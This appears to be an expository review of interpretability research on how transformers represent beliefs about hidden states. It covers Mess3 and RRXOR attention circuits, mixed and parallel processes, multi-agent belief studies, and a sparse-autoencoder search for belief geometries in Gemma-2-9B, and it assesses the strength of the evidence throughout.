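Researchers who look for circuits in a neural network usually start from a behavior, such as completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, and work backwards to the parts responsible. Piotrowski and colleagues argue for working in the other direction too. They calculated what an ideal predictor of Mess3 must represent, added the restrictions that attention imposes, and derived equations for the circuit that they could compare with the trained weights.

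Working backwards from a trained network can show which parts matter, but someone still has to guess what those parts compute, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation afterwards. An equation can be more clearly wrong. This one predicted how fast attention should decay, the relative lengths of the OV vectors, and when a network should need a second head. The team also worked backwards, since they had seen the attention weights decay before deriving the rate.

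The method requires knowing the process behind the data, and nobody has a hidden Markov model (HMM) of English. In the 2024 study, Shai and colleagues pointed out that an HMM can generate any token sequence if it is allowed infinitely many states, but that exact beliefs quickly require too much computation. For natural language, and even for board games, they expected the belief simplex to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it. The approach is therefore useful for language models only if the patterns found in small, known processes also appear where nobody can calculate them in advance.

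### Three directions in one plane

The Mess3 results also bear on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular interpretability tool. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The usual reasoning is that a model would place concepts at right angles to each other if it had enough dimensions, but packs them closer together because it has too few. Simplex argues that belief geometry undermines this reasoning.

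In Mess3, the corrections for the three tokens lie in one plane, at 120° to each other. Evidence for one state is evidence against the other two, so the three corrections have to cancel when added in equal amounts. The residual stream has 64 dimensions, so a lack of room for perpendicular directions can't be the cause. Someone who treated the corrections as three separate features would miss that they describe a single belief.

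However, the angles depend on the point they are measured from. The corrections start from the centre of the triangle, but if the corners are written as three probabilities, they are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles to each other, as Simplex notes. The beliefs between the corners are a bigger problem for SAEs, because they take a great many values and no short list of on-or-off features describes them. An SAE might cover the plane with many directions, each active in one region, and hide the fact that they belong together.

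### What accurate prediction alone would explain

One could accept all the Mess3 plots and still doubt that the networks track hidden states, because a network that represented only its next-token prediction would show the same final geometry. The chance that the next token is a 0 depends on the belief in state 1 in a very simple way:

Pr(next token is 0) − 1/3 = ½(3α − 1) · ζ · (belief in state 1 − 1/3)

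The same formula holds for the other two tokens and their states. In the running example, the multiplier is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, so the next-token probabilities form the same fractal as the beliefs, at 22% of the size. The multiplier is zero only when α or x is 1/3. The unembedding works with logarithms of probabilities, which should bend the pattern only slightly in this example because the probabilities stay between 0.28 and 0.44, where the logarithm is close to a straight line.

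The intermediate activations are harder to explain this way. Training rewards only the output, so the activations before the MLP could have any arrangement that the MLP can turn into good predictions. The constrained pattern differs in shape from the next-token pattern, and the theory predicted both this pattern and the attention weights and OV vectors that produce it. This is good evidence about how the layer combines tokens.

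The evidence is weaker that the layer combines the contributions of earlier tokens into beliefs about hidden states. One could write the same kind of sum for the next-token probabilities, with each earlier token adding a separate correction. In Mess3, each of these corrections is 0.22 times the corresponding correction to the belief, so the two sums have the same shape. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a process in which different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities.

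### When the evidence lies in combinations

RRXOR (Random-Random-XOR), the second process in the 2024 study, has this property. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if the first two were equal and 1 if they differed, and then starts again. An observer who knows that the first bit has just appeared has to remember it to predict the third, even though the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was.

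RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states. Shai and colleagues could recover the predicted arrangement of these beliefs only from all layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95. They matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31, so those predictions alone do not explain the geometry.

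However, a regression on all layers at once may combine information that the network itself never combines. A transformer can also solve the task without this geometry. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-picked weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation found in trained networks is therefore an empirical finding about training.

The constrained belief equation runs into trouble here. The following table shows how a single 0 changes the probabilities of the hidden states if the observer sees nothing else, calculated from the definition of the process:

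| Hidden state | Before any token | Just after a 0 | One step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| two random bits still to come | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| first random bit was 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| first random bit was 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| third bit will be 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| third bit will be 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The 0 matters only if it was the first random bit, and the second random bit then makes both values of the third equally likely. The correction therefore disappears after one step, which means its eigenvalue is 0. The equation thus predicts that only the current token contributes, even though earlier tokens taken together can determine the next bit exactly.

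In 2025, a small team studied what a trained network does instead, mostly during a two-and-a-half-day hackathon. They trained a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer. It reached 89% of optimal, measured as the lowest possible cross-entropy divided by the network's own. Always assigning 0 and 1 equal probability would score at least 67%. Attention decayed with distance, as in Mess3, but in the last layer instead of the first, and the team could not tell what set the rate of decay. The OV vectors clustered by token, though far less sharply than in Mess3.

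This evidence is very preliminary. It comes from one network that had not fully learned the process, and the team revised its original conclusion after finding errors in its theory and analysis. Attention might also favour recent tokens for many reasons unrelated to the constrained belief. Perhaps the first layer in such a network mainly copies recent tokens into separate directions, leaving later parts to combine them into a belief.

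### Mixed data sources

Ray, Riechers and Shai gave a clearer answer to the next-token objection in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026). They trained a four-layer transformer on unlabeled sequences, each generated by one of two Mess3 processes with different parameters. An ideal predictor has to spread its belief over six hidden states, which takes five dimensions, while its predictions for the three possible tokens vary in only two.

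A linear map recovered the full beliefs on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The trained network therefore kept distinctions that did not affect the next token but would affect later ones. The belief about each process formed its own fractal, scaled by the probability that the process had generated the sequence. As evidence accumulated, one fractal grew and the other shrank towards a point.

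Ray and colleagues conclude that interpretability tools should look for groups of directions, where only a few groups are active at a time but each uses several dimensions. They add that the geometry emerged most clearly when training started from small weights.

Ray and colleagues tested the geometry, not the attention mechanism, but the constrained belief equation has a consequence for their experiment. Each token makes up a third of the output of both processes, so the evidence about which process is running is in how tokens follow one another, not in any single token. A first layer that only added single-token corrections therefore could not tell the processes apart. This is consistent with their finding the beliefs in every layer except the first, though they did not check whether the first layer contained the constrained belief instead.

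### Many hidden variables at once

Text depends on many hidden variables, and representing a belief over every combination of them would take an enormous number of dimensions. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained in 2026 on five parallel processes instead represented a separate belief about each process. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135.

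The researchers also added noise that made the five beliefs depend on each other, so that keeping them separate lost information. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first and added more only later in training. They added more dimensions when there was more noise. This suggests that transformers tend to keep beliefs separate even when this is not the most accurate option.

This study, too, tested only the geometry. The next-token objection also applies, because the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the prediction for that process's part of the next token. The form of the output may also encourage the model to represent the processes separately. Without noise, the log-probability of a combined token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five parts, so the final activations can supply each term separately.

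Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the idea to agents that influence each other. Each agent was a small random process whose output became the input of another. In a transformer trained on the behaviour of two such agents, linear maps recovered the belief about each with an R² of at least 0.992.

They also tested whether the network uses these beliefs. They replaced the part of the activations that represents one agent's state with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the one Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. A regression alone cannot show this causal role. But the method did not work for every process they tried, and it does not show how attention computes the beliefs.

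When N agents based on Mess3 pass messages around a circle, separate beliefs need 8N dimensions, while a joint belief needs 9^N − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions versus 59,048. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% or 95% of the variation in the networks was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs.

The saving was smaller when Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions from the network. The ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. In the trained networks, the average number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation rose from 16 to 27. This could matter for language models, because text records only part of what produced it.

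### Attention in other tasks, and how training shapes it

Two papers from December 2025 examine attention more directly, though neither tests the constrained belief equation. For *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra trained networks on sequences that each used a new five-state HMM and began with an encoding of its probabilities. They compared the entropy of each network's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, with the exact value. A nine-layer transformer was off by only 0.000075 bits on average at the training sequence length.

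In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer had an average error of 0.049 bits and Mamba had 0.024. Mamba is a newer design that carries a memory from token to token and uses the input to determine how to update it. Its final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Attention is therefore not necessary for tracking hidden states or for a geometry that reflects them. This fits the view that the task determines the exact beliefs and the architecture determines the intermediate steps towards them.

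An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had an error of 0.411 bits, no better than an MLP with no mechanism for handling sequences. The changing HMMs are a likely reason. When Shai and colleagues trained LSTMs on five fixed processes, linear maps recovered the beliefs about all five.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra conclude from their measurements that attention mainly routes information and that the MLPs do most of the numerical updating. This only loosely resembles the Mess3 results. In Mess3, old evidence always fades at the same rate, so attention weights can depend on distance alone. When every sequence has its own HMM, the rate varies between sequences, and the weights would have to depend on the probabilities given at the start of the sequence.

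Piotrowski and colleagues left open why training produces circuits like theirs. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, calculated how one training step changes a single attention head. At each destination, the step raises the attention scores of sources whose vectors would reduce the error more than the current weighted average does, and lowers the scores of the rest. It also shifts each source's vector to reduce the errors of the destinations that attend to it, in proportion to their attention. The two changes reinforce each other, so sources become specialised.

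The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues gives a plausible account of how attention weights and vectors come to fit together, but it does not show that they should settle on the decay rate ζ or on the constrained belief. It also leaves out the MLP, and in Mess3 the best sum for attention to produce depends on what the MLP can then do with it.

### Looking for beliefs in a language model

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief-like shapes in Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google language model. Levinson took the 16,384 directions an SAE had found in layer 20, grouped those that lay in a shared low-dimensional space, and fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents to each group's activations. Thirteen groups passed screening as candidates. Three groups of randomly chosen directions also passed and served as controls.

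A triangular shape alone proves little, because separate features that are active in different regions can also fill a triangle. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single SAE direction in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed. Two passed both near the corners and in the interior, two only in the interior, and one only near the corners. The results table shows no control passing, although its caption mentions one that did.

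This test rules out the simplest alternative, in which one direction contains all the useful information. But the position combines information from several directions, as many as 26 in one of the successful groups, so it could outperform each of them without representing a belief. Comparing it with the best pair of directions would be a stricter test.

Levinson also pushed activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the generated text changed as expected. Four of the five successful groups did not qualify for this, because too few of their corners had a meaning that a second language model could recognise in text. The fifth seemed to represent grammatical person and scored 0.419 out of 1, the highest result. The controls scored between 0.150 and 0.358, about the same range as most of the other groups.

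The evidence is uncertain even for this group. The evaluating model could rarely identify the second-person corner, and in the interior, where a belief would be divided between possibilities, position predicted worse than the best single direction. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says that confirming them would require text whose hidden state is known. The search covered one layer of one model and did not examine attention, so it does not show whether a language model builds any of these shapes by adding up a correction for each token.
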